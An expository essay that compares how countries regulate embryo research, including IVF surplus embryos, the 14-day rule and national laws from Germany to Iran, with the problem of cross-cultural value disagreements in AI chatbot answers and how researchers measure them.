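# What embryo research regulation can teach about AI value disagreements between cultures

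## The facts behind the two disputes

Embryo research regulation consists of the laws, licensing and professional guidance that govern what clinics and laboratories may do with human embryos outside the body. People disagree deeply about what they owe an embryo. Some believe that destroying one wrongs a human being, others that it is a cluster of cells to which people owe nothing, and many hold views in between. Governments have had to make rules despite this disagreement because fertility clinics were already creating embryos.

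Countries have relied mainly on three methods to handle moral disagreement over embryo research. Under national divergence, each country sets its own rule and tolerates different rules elsewhere. A compromise commission is a group of experts and lay members asked to propose rules that people with opposed moral views can live under. A moratorium suspends a practice for a stated period or until stated conditions are met.

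Companies that build AI models now face a comparable disagreement. A chatbot that responds to questions about marriage, blasphemy or abortion will give answers that some communities reject, and it serves both those communities and their opponents. Whether methods designed to regulate embryo research could help depends on the facts of both disputes.

### Why IVF leaves spare embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising a human egg outside the body. The woman first takes hormones so that her ovaries ripen several eggs at once. *What happens*, a patient guide from Britain's NHS, describes the remaining steps. A doctor collects the eggs while the woman is sedated, and laboratory staff fertilise them with sperm. The clinic calls the next day to say how many embryos it has. A few days later, a doctor passes an embryo into the womb through a thin tube. The clinic may freeze any other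 suitable embryos for later attempts.

Clinics make more embryos than they transfer because most transfers fail. In the UK in 2024, the average birth rate per embryo transferred was 30%, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British clinics. The rate was 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8% for those aged 43 to 44. If a patient has four embryos, each with an independent 30% chance of leading to a birth, there is about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four will fail, so making four is not excessive. But there is also a 30% chance that the first will succeed, leaving three that the patient may never want.

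Making embryos one at a time would avoid the surplus, but each new round of ovarian stimulation costs money and carries medical risk, as *Perspectives on Spare Embryos amongst IVF users*, a study from the Indian state of Karnataka, explains. Because twin pregnancies endanger mothers and babies, British clinics now put back a single embryo in 84% of transfers, which leaves more embryos to freeze. The HFEA says this is part of the reason frozen embryos accounted for 48% of IVF cycles in 2024, up from 24% ten years earlier.

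The resulting stocks are large, but their exact size is unknown. US clinics froze nearly 2 million embryos between 2004 and 2013 and transferred fewer than half of them, according to *Analysis of Surplus Cryopreserved Blastocysts in Fresh Donor Oocyte Cycles*. In *Surplus embryo donation*, Gilbar and Tamir (2025) cite estimates of 500,000 to somewhat over 620,000 embryos in storage in the United States, 71,000 in Australia and 61,000 in Japan, but warn that the data are scarce and old. Patients can usually keep paying for storage, have the clinic discard the embryos, donate them to research or, where the law allows, donate them to someone else who wants a child.

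### From fertilisation to the primitive streak

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly and within days forms a compact cluster of cells called the morula. At the earliest stages every cell is totipotent, meaning that it can become any part of the embryo or its supporting tissues, including the placenta. The cells then arrange themselves into a hollow ball, the blastocyst. Its outer layer forms much of the placenta. The inner cell mass, a clump inside the ball, contains the cells that will form the body. These cells are pluripotent, meaning that they can become any tissue of the body. Around day six or seven the blastocyst starts to burrow into the lining of the womb, a process called implantation.

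About 14 days after fertilisation, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears. It establishes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, in which a single layer of cells turns into the three layers from which the organs grow. Around the same time, the embryo loses the ability to split into twins. Scientists continue to call it an embryo until eight weeks, and a fetus after that.

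Laboratories routinely keep embryos alive for up to a week. A few teams have reached 12 or 13 days, though without the maternal tissue that surrounds an embryo in a pregnancy, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body. The Council found no study that had gone past day 14. Most countries that permit embryo research forbid growing embryos beyond that day, a limit known as the 14-day rule. The British committee that proposed the rule linked it to the primitive streak and to the embryo's inability to feel pain.

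### Embryo research, stem cells and heritable genome editing

Embryo research here means studying live human embryos in the laboratory, for instance to improve IVF or to find out why pregnancies miscarry. The embryos are destroyed at the end. In the UK nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman, and the laboratory must destroy it when the licensed work is over. Most research embryos are left over from IVF. British scientists may also create embryos for research from donated eggs and sperm if they can show an exceptional need. However, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found only 3 published UK studies that had used embryos created for research, compared with 121 that had used donated embryos.

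Embryonic stem cells come from the inner cell mass of a blastocyst, and removing them destroys the embryo. In a dish the cells keep dividing and can still become any tissue, so one embryo can supply many laboratories for years, and a scientist may work with its cells without ever handling an embryo. Researchers have since learned to return ordinary adult cells to a similar state. Donations of embryos to UK research fell from around 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. A companion briefing on ethics from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports a suggestion that the availability of these reprogrammed adult cells partly explains the fall, though nobody has properly studied the cause.

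Genome editing deliberately alters a chosen DNA sequence in a living cell. Most medical uses affect only the patient. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo. The Nuffield Foundation's *Heritable genome editing* explains that the altered sequence would be present in every cell of the future person, including their eggs or sperm, and could therefore pass to their descendants. This raises a worry separate from the destruction of embryos, because an error would harm people who do not yet exist.

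### What people think an embryo is owed

A being has moral status if its own needs or interests count, regardless of its importance to others. Catholic teaching gives the embryo full protection from conception. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, applies that teaching to laboratory techniques and repeats the rule from the earlier instruction *Donum Vitae* that the human being must be "respected and treated as a person from the moment of conception".

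*Donum Vitae* did not define the embryo as a person, and the Congregation concedes that no experiment can detect a soul. It argues that human development is one continuous process in one being whose nature never changes, so there is no later moment at which that being could acquire its value, and it must have had that value from the start. The Congregation also has a fallback argument that assumes much less. Quoting Pope John Paul II, it holds that the mere probability that a person is present would be enough to forbid killing an embryo.

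The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith holds that reason can recognise this principle without faith, and that all legislation on the subject should rest on it. Someone who accepts that can hardly regard a neighbouring country's permissive law as a harmless local custom. The Congregation rejects IVF on the additional ground that it separates procreation from the sexual union of husband and wife, and it sees no morally acceptable future for the embryos already in storage. It calls heritable editing illicit "in its current state" because nobody can yet control the risks to offspring. Better technique might one day meet that objection, but editing an embryo would still require IVF.

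Christians disagree about when the soul originates. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics records views that place its origin at conception, at individuation (the point at which there is definitely one individual) or at quickening, when a pregnant woman first feels movement. Individuation matters to the Catholic argument because the Congregation asks how "a human individual" could fail to be a human person, and an embryo that may yet become twins is arguably not one individual. A defender can reply that an organism that later divides was still an organism beforehand, or can fall back on the argument from probability.

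Gradualists believe that an embryo begins with little or no moral status and gains it as it develops. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, thinks this view fits most people's intuitions but notes that it leaves open when the embryo has gained enough status for research to stop. Two gradualists can therefore support different time limits. Other people base moral status on a single feature, such as the capacity to feel pain, or on the embryo's potential to become a person. Some think the embryo deserves respect as a symbol of human life even if it has no status of its own. The view furthest from the Vatican's is that moral status depends on capacities an early embryo wholly lacks, which would mean that it needs no special protection. More embryology is unlikely to reconcile this view with the Vatican's because, as Chan argues, the two start from different accounts of which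 properties create moral value.

Jewish and Islamic thinkers often tie moral status to later stages. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' summary of the literature, in Judaism full moral status comes at birth, and 40 days is an important earlier point because the soul is thought to be first present then. The duty to save life also carries great weight, and many Jewish thinkers therefore accept that research which might cure disease may use embryos that nobody intends to implant. Many Islamic commentators hold that life begins when the soul enters, between 40 and 120 days after fertilisation. According to some Islamic writings, the embryo has sanctity even before then and should not ordinarily be destroyed, though research may be an exception.

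The range from 40 to 120 days reflects a disagreement among Muslims. Schools of thought that share a commitment to protecting early life differ over when research is permissible. Patients' opinions also vary. Gilbar and Tamir surveyed 286 current and former IVF patients in Israel, 80% of them Jewish and 20% Muslim. Israeli law does not allow people to donate embryos to others who want a child, but 62% would have consented to do so. About a quarter of the reasons patients gave for refusing concerned Jewish religious law. Half the sample was secular, so the survey is better evidence about Israeli patients than about either religion.

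### How an AI model comes to express values

Suppose a couple asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to discard their frozen embryos. The reply depends on several stages of training and on instructions given after training. Probably no engineer wrote an answer to that question.

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, a disproportionate share of it in English, by adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). A model that learns how people write about embryos also learns which opinions are common and the words people usually use to express them. After this training, it could continue a papal instruction or a clinic's brochure about equally well.

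Training on human preferences narrows that range. In the standard procedure, raters working for the developer compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then fits a score *r* to each answer, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and trains the model to favour high-scoring answers. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that leaves the decision to the couple and 40% prefer one that warns against discarding embryos, the fitted scores differ by only about 0.4, but a model trained hard towards the higher score may give the majority's reply nearly every time. The choice of raters can therefore change the model's answers considerably, and researchers have found that models' answers match opinion in some countries much better than in others.

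Developers also write behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are examples. Staff can use a specification to guide raters, to produce example answers for training, or to have another AI model grade replies against it. Training may produce only part of the behaviour it describes. A policy of balance still involves a moral choice. A specification might tell the model to set out several views on contested questions, but a reader who believes that embryos are persons could object that a balanced reply about discarding them wrongly treats their personhood as an open question.

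The last influence comes at deployment, when a business, school or ministry that builds a service on the model can add standing instructions, such as to keep to medical facts or to answer in accordance with Catholic teaching. The model receives these instructions along with each user's question. Changing them takes only minutes because it doesn't involve changing the model's parameters, but they work only as far as the earlier training lets the model follow them.

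One model can serve users in nearly every country because training, the expensive part, happens once. The developer then runs copies of the model in data centres and sells access over the internet. The model has learned many languages from the same body of text, so a new market requires more computing capacity but not a new model. The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in some places, notably China. Elsewhere, a couple in Manila and a couple in Copenhagen can ask the same model about their frozen embryos, even though their clinics work under different laws.

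## Sorting the disagreement and testing the comparison

Suppose a religious community dislikes what a chatbot told the couple with frozen embryos. Anyone trying to settle the dispute needs to know exactly what the community objects to, because a remedy that resolves one objection may do nothing for another. They also need evidence that the model's answers differ from what the community believes, and a reason to think embryo regulation is a useful precedent.

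### Four complaints about an AI system

A community may complain that an AI system does something wrong. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Since the Catholic Church extends that protection to embryos from conception, a Catholic could object to a clinic using AI to rank embryos and choose which to discard. This objection doesn't depend on who sees the ranking. The Catholic would still object if no Catholics used the clinic, just as opponents of embryo research object to experiments in laboratories they will never enter.

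Other people object to being exposed to something they consider wrong. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LGBT issues, which people may treat as a matter of individual rights in the United States and as a violation of traditional moral codes in many Arab countries. A father in Amman who gets a reply approving of same-sex marriage may want to keep it off his family's phones without wanting to stop Americans from reading it, so a filter might satisfy him. The embryo precedent offers little help with this kind of objection because hardly anyone comes across a research embryo by accident.

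A complaint of complicity is an objection to having to help with something one considers wrong. For example, a Catholic nurse might object if her hospital requires her to book embryo disposals through an AI scheduling tool. Taxpayers who fund the tool and users whose conversations the developer keeps for training might also complain, although they contribute much less directly. The hospital could resolve the nurse's complaint by excusing her from the task. That would not address the objection of a colleague who thinks the disposals are wrong in themselves, because they would continue.

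The last complaint is that a system shapes the young against the community's beliefs. Indonesian schools teach the state philosophy, Pancasila, which begins with belief in one God. If those schools adopted a chatbot tutor that treated belief in God as one personal preference among many, a parent could read a week of transcripts and find nothing to report. The parent is worried about what the child will believe after several years of lessons. Some evidence points to gradual influence on adults. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models centred on Western values can make the values in international users' writing more alike. Changing a child's convictions would be a larger effect than those findings show.

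Secular people have similar worries. A founder of Locai Labs, a British AI company, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that a country without its own AI systems would "import the assumptions and blind spots of others". The company sells a rival to ChatGPT, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

One person can hold several of these complaints at once. To separate them, it helps to ask which would remain if a perfect filter hid the offending answers from everyone in the community. The father in Amman would have no objection left, but the Catholic opponent of embryo ranking would object as much as before.

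### Comparing a model's answers with a nation's

Researchers usually use opinion surveys to measure how far a model's values are from a country's. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study interview a representative sample of people in each country, typically at least 1,200, and ask them all the same questions. Their combined data cover 156,658 people in 92 countries. A researcher can ask a model these questions and compare its answers with each country's.

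Averages can mislead here. One of the questions is whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If half a country chooses 1 and half chooses 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answered 5 or 6 would match that average while expressing a view that nobody in the country holds. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, therefore compares the whole spread of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form this is

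D = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

where P(i) is the share of people who give answer i and Q(i) is the probability that the model gives it. D is zero when the two match. If a country splits evenly between yes and no but the model says yes 90% of the time, D is about 0.51.

Johnson applied the method to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Its answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. This is surprising because most research finds that models lean towards Western values. The result concerns one question and an old model, but it is a good reason to measure gaps topic by topic before calling a model "Western".

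Differences between countries are fairly large. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to guess people's countries from their survey answers, using 500 people, 100 each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, a classifier can be accurate by adding up many small differences, so this result is compatible with deep disagreement inside each country.

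The same team built a dataset to teach models these differences. They kept the 41 groups of survey questions about what people ought to do and dropped 18 others, including those on how often people attend religious services. They then used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each containing a dilemma, a reply that fits one person's answers and a reply that does not.

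To test the result, the researchers trained a small model on one country's examples at a time and gave it 900 new dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers compared each average score with the country's score in GLOBE, an older study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training left an average gap up to 27.7% smaller than strong alternatives did. In a separate test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values.

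Several limitations make these results less convincing. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies and was also one of the three models that had written the training examples, so it may have favoured its own style. Middle managers are an unusual group to represent a nation. The human evaluators saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. They also judged what was typical of their country rather than what they agreed with, so an Indian Muslim could correctly call a reply typical of India and still reject it.

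### Datasets from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka

Other researchers have started from local questions instead of a worldwide survey. Entrants in PlurVA-LLM, a 2026 competition, had to adapt a model to pick the locally preferred answer to questions from three countries. The Chinese questions describe value conflicts in daily life, the Indonesian ones are dilemmas based on Pancasila, and the Sri Lankan ones draw on the values of local participants.

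For one entry, described in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a single small model on 790 Chinese, 366 Indonesian and 203 Sri Lankan questions, plus 85 adapted from a Sinhala exam dataset. On 5,475 test questions, the model gave the preferred answer 78.5% of the time for China, 71.5% for Indonesia and 91.6% for Sri Lanka. The question formats differ, so the scores do not show which country's questions were hardest.

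The Indonesian data show how much disagreement a single national answer can hide. Five citizens answered each question, and on 72 of the 366 training questions two answers tied for first place, with no more than two votes each. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's model scored 65.1% when trained on the majority answer alone and 68.9% when trained on every vote, so discarding minority votes made it worse even at the competition's own task. Minorities can also be missing from the data altogether. The Sri Lankan questions are all in Sinhala, so a high score on them is little evidence of how well the model would serve the country's Tamil speakers.

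To cover more of the world, Chen and colleagues collected 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages and tested how well 17 models could judge whether the values in each answer were appropriate. Accuracy varied considerably with language and topic. In a preliminary exercise, they told Google's Gemini to play people from ten national backgrounds and judge 500 answers. Every pair of personas agreed on fewer than 90% of the answers, and the Arab persona agreed with the German and French ones on fewer than 70%. The exercise measured Gemini's predictions of how such people would judge the answers, not their actual judgments, and those predictions may partly reflect stereotypes.

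The marking scheme also assumes a moral position. On issues that annotators classed as open to disagreement, an answer had to respect local law and feeling, cover the missing perspectives and avoid pushing one side. A believer who considers such an issue settled would want a one-sided answer, which the scheme marks as a failure.

### When wording or language changes the answer

All these measures assume that a model has a reasonably stable answer to compare, but Johnson found otherwise in models from 2022. When she asked Google's LaMDA about family, its answers differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Similar changes in wording also affected PaLM's answers about religion. In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies in which models' moral judgements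 shifted significantly from one language to another.

Suppose people in one country average 4 on a question with a ten-point scale and people in another average 6. If a model answers 4.5 to one wording and 5.5 to another, the researcher's choice of wording determines which country it appears to resemble. A critic and a developer could each run an honest test and publish opposite conclusions.

Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging over many versions of a question. Johnson averages over paraphrases and corrects for the model's general preference for certain answer words. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke asked their model each Chinese and Indonesian question with the options in four different orders. That improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on the Chinese questions and 2.6 on the Indonesian ones, so the order of the options seems to have been a minor problem there. But a user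 in Cairo asks once, in Arabic and in her own words, and the reply she gets may be far from the average.

Shifts between languages are harder to interpret. A model that gives a more conservative answer in Arabic than in English may be inconsistent, or it may be adapting its answer to what Arabic speakers tend to believe, which some communities would welcome. Agarwal and colleagues kept all their examples in English to separate values from language, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

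Someone designing a settlement can use surveys to find the topics on which a model and a population probably differ. Surveys are weak evidence about any particular conversation. They also can't show which of the four complaints people have, or whether they have any, since people often put up with answers they disagree with.

### Harding's case for the British IVF settlement

Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) makes the best-known argument that embryo regulation is a model for AI. Harding was Global Head of Policy at Google DeepMind and had earlier advised Britain's deputy prime minister. According to her publisher, Princeton University Press, she looks to the space race, IVF and the internet, and rejects the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb.

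Harding's IVF example begins in 1978, when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born. The British government appointed the Warnock Committee, which consulted widely and recommended the 14-day rule, and Parliament eventually created a regulator. A review in the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, summarises her argument that the committee managed this during the culture wars of the 1980s, and that IVF then stopped being a target of political attacks in Britain while the fight continued in the United States. Harding compares this with language models today. If a democracy could set limits on IVF while its citizens still disagreed about embryos, it should be able to set limits on AI without first resolving its citizens' disagreements.

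The settlement has lasted. In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics credited the Warnock report's ethical foundations for the success of the 1990 Act, which has governed British fertility treatment and embryo research for more than 35 years. The Council also warned that scientific advances are increasingly testing the Act's boundaries. How much the committee contributed to the calm is less clear. Britain and the United States also differ in religion, in the politics of abortion and in how they divide power between national and local government, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effects of these differences from the committee's.

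Reviewers have raised other doubts. Williams, in *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, questions how much one nation's example can teach a global industry, and notes that companies have a commercial motive to resist regulation. He also worries about how long Britain took. The Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth. A law that came as long after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would arrive in late 2034. The Morning Star's reviewer likes the case studies but complains that Harding's "we" means official society, with no mention of the labour movement. That matters for disputes about values, because people who had no part in a compromise have less reason to accept it.

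### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Embryo law regulates visible acts, such as keeping an embryo in a dish past a certain day or transferring it to a woman, which a statute can name and forbid. Some uses of AI are just as definite, such as ranking embryos for disposal. But someone who complains that AI is shaping children can point only to a tendency across millions of conversations. That tendency may also change. Smakman and Davies (2024) explain in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that an AI system can perform very differently in different settings and can change when its developer updates it. A regulator who had approved an AI tutor in one school could not be sure how it would behave in another, or in the same school a year later.

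An AI regulator might have fewer places to inspect than Britain's HFEA, which licenses the laboratories where scientists study the few embryos donated to research. Chatbots are on every phone, but only a few companies train the leading models, and Smakman and Davies report that a small number of American firms control most of the computing and data infrastructure needed to develop them. This advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

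The 14-day rule is also unusually easy to apply. Two inspectors who disagree about the moral status of embryos can look at the same laboratory record and agree on how many days have passed. The marking scheme that Chen and colleagues used is harder to apply. An answer had to pass seven checks, including one for hidden steering or one-sidedness and another for inappropriate use of sensitive examples, and the researchers still had five language models look for problems that the human annotators had missed. A few rules for chatbots could be nearly as simple as a day count, such as a rule that a system must disclose that it is an AI. But many objectors want something closer to a rule requiring respect for religious belief, which could not be that simple.

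Authority also differs, because a public body with legal powers licenses British embryo research, while an AI developer writes its own behaviour specification and can revise it at will. Smakman and Davies studied how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that voluntary schemes run by industry are no substitute for regulators with real enforcement powers. They concede that there is "no perfect analogy for AI", and embryo research was not among their cases. The regulators they studied mostly deal with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as a poisonous medicine or a collapsing bank, and mainly have to find and prevent them. Embryo regulators had to act while citizens disagreed about whether there was a harm at all. I think this is the strongest reason to take Harding's example seriously, despite its poor fit in other respects.

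Embryo rules also rely on professions that can discipline their members. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) draws on work by the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt to contrast medicine with software development. Doctors share the goal of restoring and maintaining health, inherit a long ethical tradition and can lose their licences for misconduct. Software developers usually need no licence, the market sets their goals, and their professional associations cannot stop them from working. A doctor whose employer wants to break an embryo rule can therefore protect their career by refusing, while an engineer who refuses in a similar position may only be putting their job at risk.

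Written principles seem to do little without such sanctions. Corrêa and colleagues describe an experiment that presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with workplace ethical dilemmas and found no evidence that a professional code of ethics influenced their decisions. In interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, one person who was asked about responsibility answered, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". These studies predate today's chatbots and did not cover the staff who write behaviour specifications. A government could also bypass the profession and license the company, much as the HFEA licenses clinics, but it would then have to do without a professional who, like a doctor, can independently refuse on grounds of conscience.

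### Questions to put to each method

Whoever writes a rule must be able to identify the act it covers, whether that is an output, a deployment or a training decision. For the Indonesian parent, the nearest substitute for such an act may be a fixed set of questions about God that an examiner asks the tutor every term.

For a limit to be checkable, inspectors from opposed communities should reach the same verdict from the same evidence. If the limit applies to a language model, the verdict should also stay the same when the inspectors reword or translate the questions they ask it.

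Disagreements differ in how easily objectors can opt out. An opponent of IVF can decline treatment, and a user can delete an app, but a pupil whose school requires an AI tutor cannot easily avoid it. Opting out can end objectors' exposure to a practice and often their complicity in it, but it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who thinks the practice is wrong wherever it happens.

The two cases differ in who has authority to decide. Parliament could bind every clinic in Britain, including those whose staff disliked the result. For an AI model used worldwide, the developer, its home government, the user's government and the user's religious community may all claim the right to decide, and none has authority that all the others accept.

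## Letting each country decide: embryo law in practice

In Europe, the idea that countries could differ on embryo research became almost official. In 2000, an ethics group advising the European Commission wrote that it was up to each member state to forbid or authorise such research.

The resulting rules vary widely. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), compared the laws of forty members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom let scientists create embryos for research. Fourteen other countries banned that but generally allowed research on surplus IVF embryos. Slovakia, Germany and Austria, like Italy, prohibited embryo research in principle, with narrow exceptions. Andorra, Latvia, Croatia and Malta expressly banned all research on embryonic stem cells, and the remaining sixteen had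 no rules on the matter. Research-intensive countries are more permissive. The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days* (2021) cites a survey of 22 of them, in which 17 allowed embryo research and 12 of those 17 applied the 14-day limit.

Such counts depend on what the compiler treats as a rule. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) lists Russia and Turkey among the countries that ban embryo research. The European Court of Human Rights classed both as having no regulation, and described practice in Turkey as restrictive and in Russia as fairly permissive.

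The table compares six cases on two questions that countries often answer differently.

| | Research that destroys embryos | Eggs, sperm or embryos from outside the couple |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A crime | Sperm legal, eggs not |
| Italy | A crime | Illegal from 2004, legal since 2014 |
| United States | No national ban; states differ | Legal |
| Israel | Legal, with no fixed day limit | Eggs and sperm legal, embryos not |
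| Sunni-majority states | Varies | Usually prohibited |
| Iran | Legal on spare embryos | Embryos legal between married couples |

### Germany and Italy: criminal law and the courts

Germany's *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) is a criminal statute. A doctor may fertilise an egg only to make the woman it came from pregnant. The doctor may not fertilise more eggs than she can receive in one treatment cycle, or transfer more than three embryos. Anyone who uses an embryo for a purpose other than its preservation faces up to three years in prison. *Embryo Donation*, published by DRZE, Germany's reference centre for bioethics, explains that the limit on fertilisation is meant to prevent surplus embryos.

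The Act treats a fertilised egg as an embryo once the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. German clinics therefore freeze eggs after a sperm has entered but before the nuclei fuse, and thaw them for later attempts at pregnancy. This gives patients much of the benefit of frozen embryos.

The arguments for these rules rest on two different values, and a German could accept either argument and reject the other. The usual argument for protecting the embryo appeals to human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable in its opening clause. That clause was written in reaction to the crimes of the Nazi state, and no amendment may remove it. Germany defended its ban on egg donation at the Strasbourg court by arguing that dividing motherhood between a genetic mother and a birth mother could damage the child's sense of identity.

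Doctors and judges have since changed how the Act works. The German Medical Association first read it as a "rule of three", under which a clinic could fertilise no more than three eggs. Many doctors and courts later adopted a looser reading, which takes into account that some fertilised eggs will stop developing. According to *Wandel in der Implementation des Deutschen Embryonenschutzgesetzes*, an article on this change, the looser reading gives German patients pregnancy rates comparable with those abroad. Rosenau (2019), in *The Human Right of Reproduction*, reports that lawyers still dispute whether the Act permits this reading.

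In 2010 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that the Act did not punish genetic testing of embryos before transfer. The case involved a Berlin doctor who had reported himself to prosecutors. In response, Parliament made such testing an offence in 2011, with exceptions for couples whose children would very probably have a serious genetic illness and for abnormalities likely to cause stillbirth or miscarriage. The woman must receive counselling, and an ethics committee must approve each case. DRZE's *Legal Regulation of PGD in Germany* dates the detailed rules for testing centres to February 2014, more than two years after the law took effect.

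Italy had no statute on IVF until Law 40 of 2004, which was among the strictest in Europe. Clinics could create at most three embryos and had to transfer them all at once. They could freeze embryos only in an unforeseen emergency affecting the woman's health. The law also banned destroying embryos and using donated eggs or sperm. A scientist who experimented on an embryo for any purpose except protecting that embryo risked two to six years in prison and a fine of at least €50,000.

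Opponents forced a referendum in June 2005 on repealing parts of the law, including the research restrictions. An Italian referendum is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. The Catholic bishops urged people to stay at home, and only about a quarter voted. The people who abstained included both committed supporters of the law and people with no opinion, so the result is weak evidence of how many Italians supported the law.

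Patients had more success in court. In 2007 a judge in Cagliari found that Law 40 did not explicitly ban genetic testing of embryos, and that a ministry had added the ban by decree. In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the duty to transfer all embryos at once, because they exposed women to repeated hormone treatment and to multiple pregnancies. In 2014 it struck down the ban on donated eggs and sperm. The judges accepted that ethical concerns could justify restrictions, but not a blanket ban when milder rules would protect the other interests at stake.

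The ban on research remained after the rulings. When a court strikes down part of a compromise, it can leave a set of rules that no one would have chosen. Parliament had tried to prevent surplus embryos, so it had made little provision for them. Once clinics could create more than three embryos, surpluses became routine, yet nobody could destroy them or give them to science. In 2010, a commission appointed by the health ministry explained that a clinic may discard an embryo only if it is no longer viable, but staff cannot establish that without thawing it, and they cannot refreeze it afterwards. The commission concluded that the embryos might have to stay in storage indefinitely.

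### The United States and Israel: few national limits

The United States has no national statute on embryo research. Congress withholds federal money from it, but a privately funded laboratory can legally grow an embryo past day 14 unless state law forbids it. Matthews and colleagues found that American scientists nevertheless appear to respect the 14-day limit.

US state laws differ about as much as national laws do in Europe. Louisiana has treated the IVF embryo as a legal person since 1986 and prohibits its intentional destruction. California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research in 2004. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics suspended treatment, and within three weeks the legislature gave them immunity.

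In US states where no statute settles the question, judges decide what happens to a separated couple's embryos. Tennessee's supreme court ruled in 1992 that, if the couple has no prior agreement, the person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win. New York's highest court enforced a couple's agreement to give their embryos to research, although the woman had changed her mind. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce an agreement that would have made a man a father against his will. Because these were disputes between former partners, none of the three courts had to decide whether scientists in general may destroy embryos.

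Israel regulates embryo research but sets no day limit, according to Matthews and colleagues. It also pays for IVF for women up to the age of 45, until they have two children with their current partner. The best-known Israeli case, *Nachmani*, concerned a couple who separated before a surrogate could carry their embryos. The husband, who had since had children with another woman, opposed using the embryos. The Supreme Court first decided for him, then reheard the case with eleven judges and decided for the wife by seven votes to four. The majority gave most weight to the fact that she had no other way to have a genetic child.

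### Sunni-majority states and Iran: who may provide the egg

In 1980 the head of Egypt's Al-Azhar, the most influential centre of Sunni learning, issued a fatwa (a scholar's opinion on religious law) about IVF. He permitted married couples to use IVF with their own egg and sperm but prohibited the use of anyone else's, which he said would confuse the child's lineage and resemble adultery. Most Sunni-majority countries follow that position, some by statute and others through medical codes or clinic practice. Turkey, a secular state, bans both egg and sperm donation.

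This rule doesn't settle what a laboratory may do with a spare embryo, because the objection is about parentage. In 2003 a council of jurists in Mecca accepted taking stem cells from surplus IVF embryos if the couple agreed. A Sunni authority may therefore tolerate research that would lead to prison in Italy, while rejecting egg donation, which is now legal there.

In Iran, by contrast, where most people are Shia Muslims, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, permitted egg and sperm donation under certain conditions in 1999, although other senior Shia scholars disagreed. A 2003 law allowed married couples to donate embryos to infertile married couples. That same year, the Royan Institute in Tehran announced an Iranian line of embryonic stem cells. Khamenei had supported such work, even though it destroys embryos.

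### Four explanations for the differences

Religion explains the rules on donation fairly well. The differences between Iran's rules and those of its Sunni neighbours largely follow the differences between their religious authorities. Religion is a poorer guide to the rules on research. Three of the four European countries that expressly banned embryonic stem cell research (Andorra, Croatia and Malta) are historically Catholic, but so is Belgium, which allows scientists to create embryos for research. Anyone who inferred a country's law from its Catholicism would be wrong about either Belgium or Italy. A developer who based an AI model's answers for a country on its majority religion could make the same mistake.

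Party politics mattered in Italy, where a parliamentary committee reported in 2002 that the liveliest debates over the bill were between supporters of a secular state and those who wanted a religious approach. But judges, who do not answer to parties, later removed much of what the winning side had enacted. The United States has gone without a national statute through periods of control by both parties. German parties let their members vote freely on embryo testing in 2011, so party discipline cannot explain that result.

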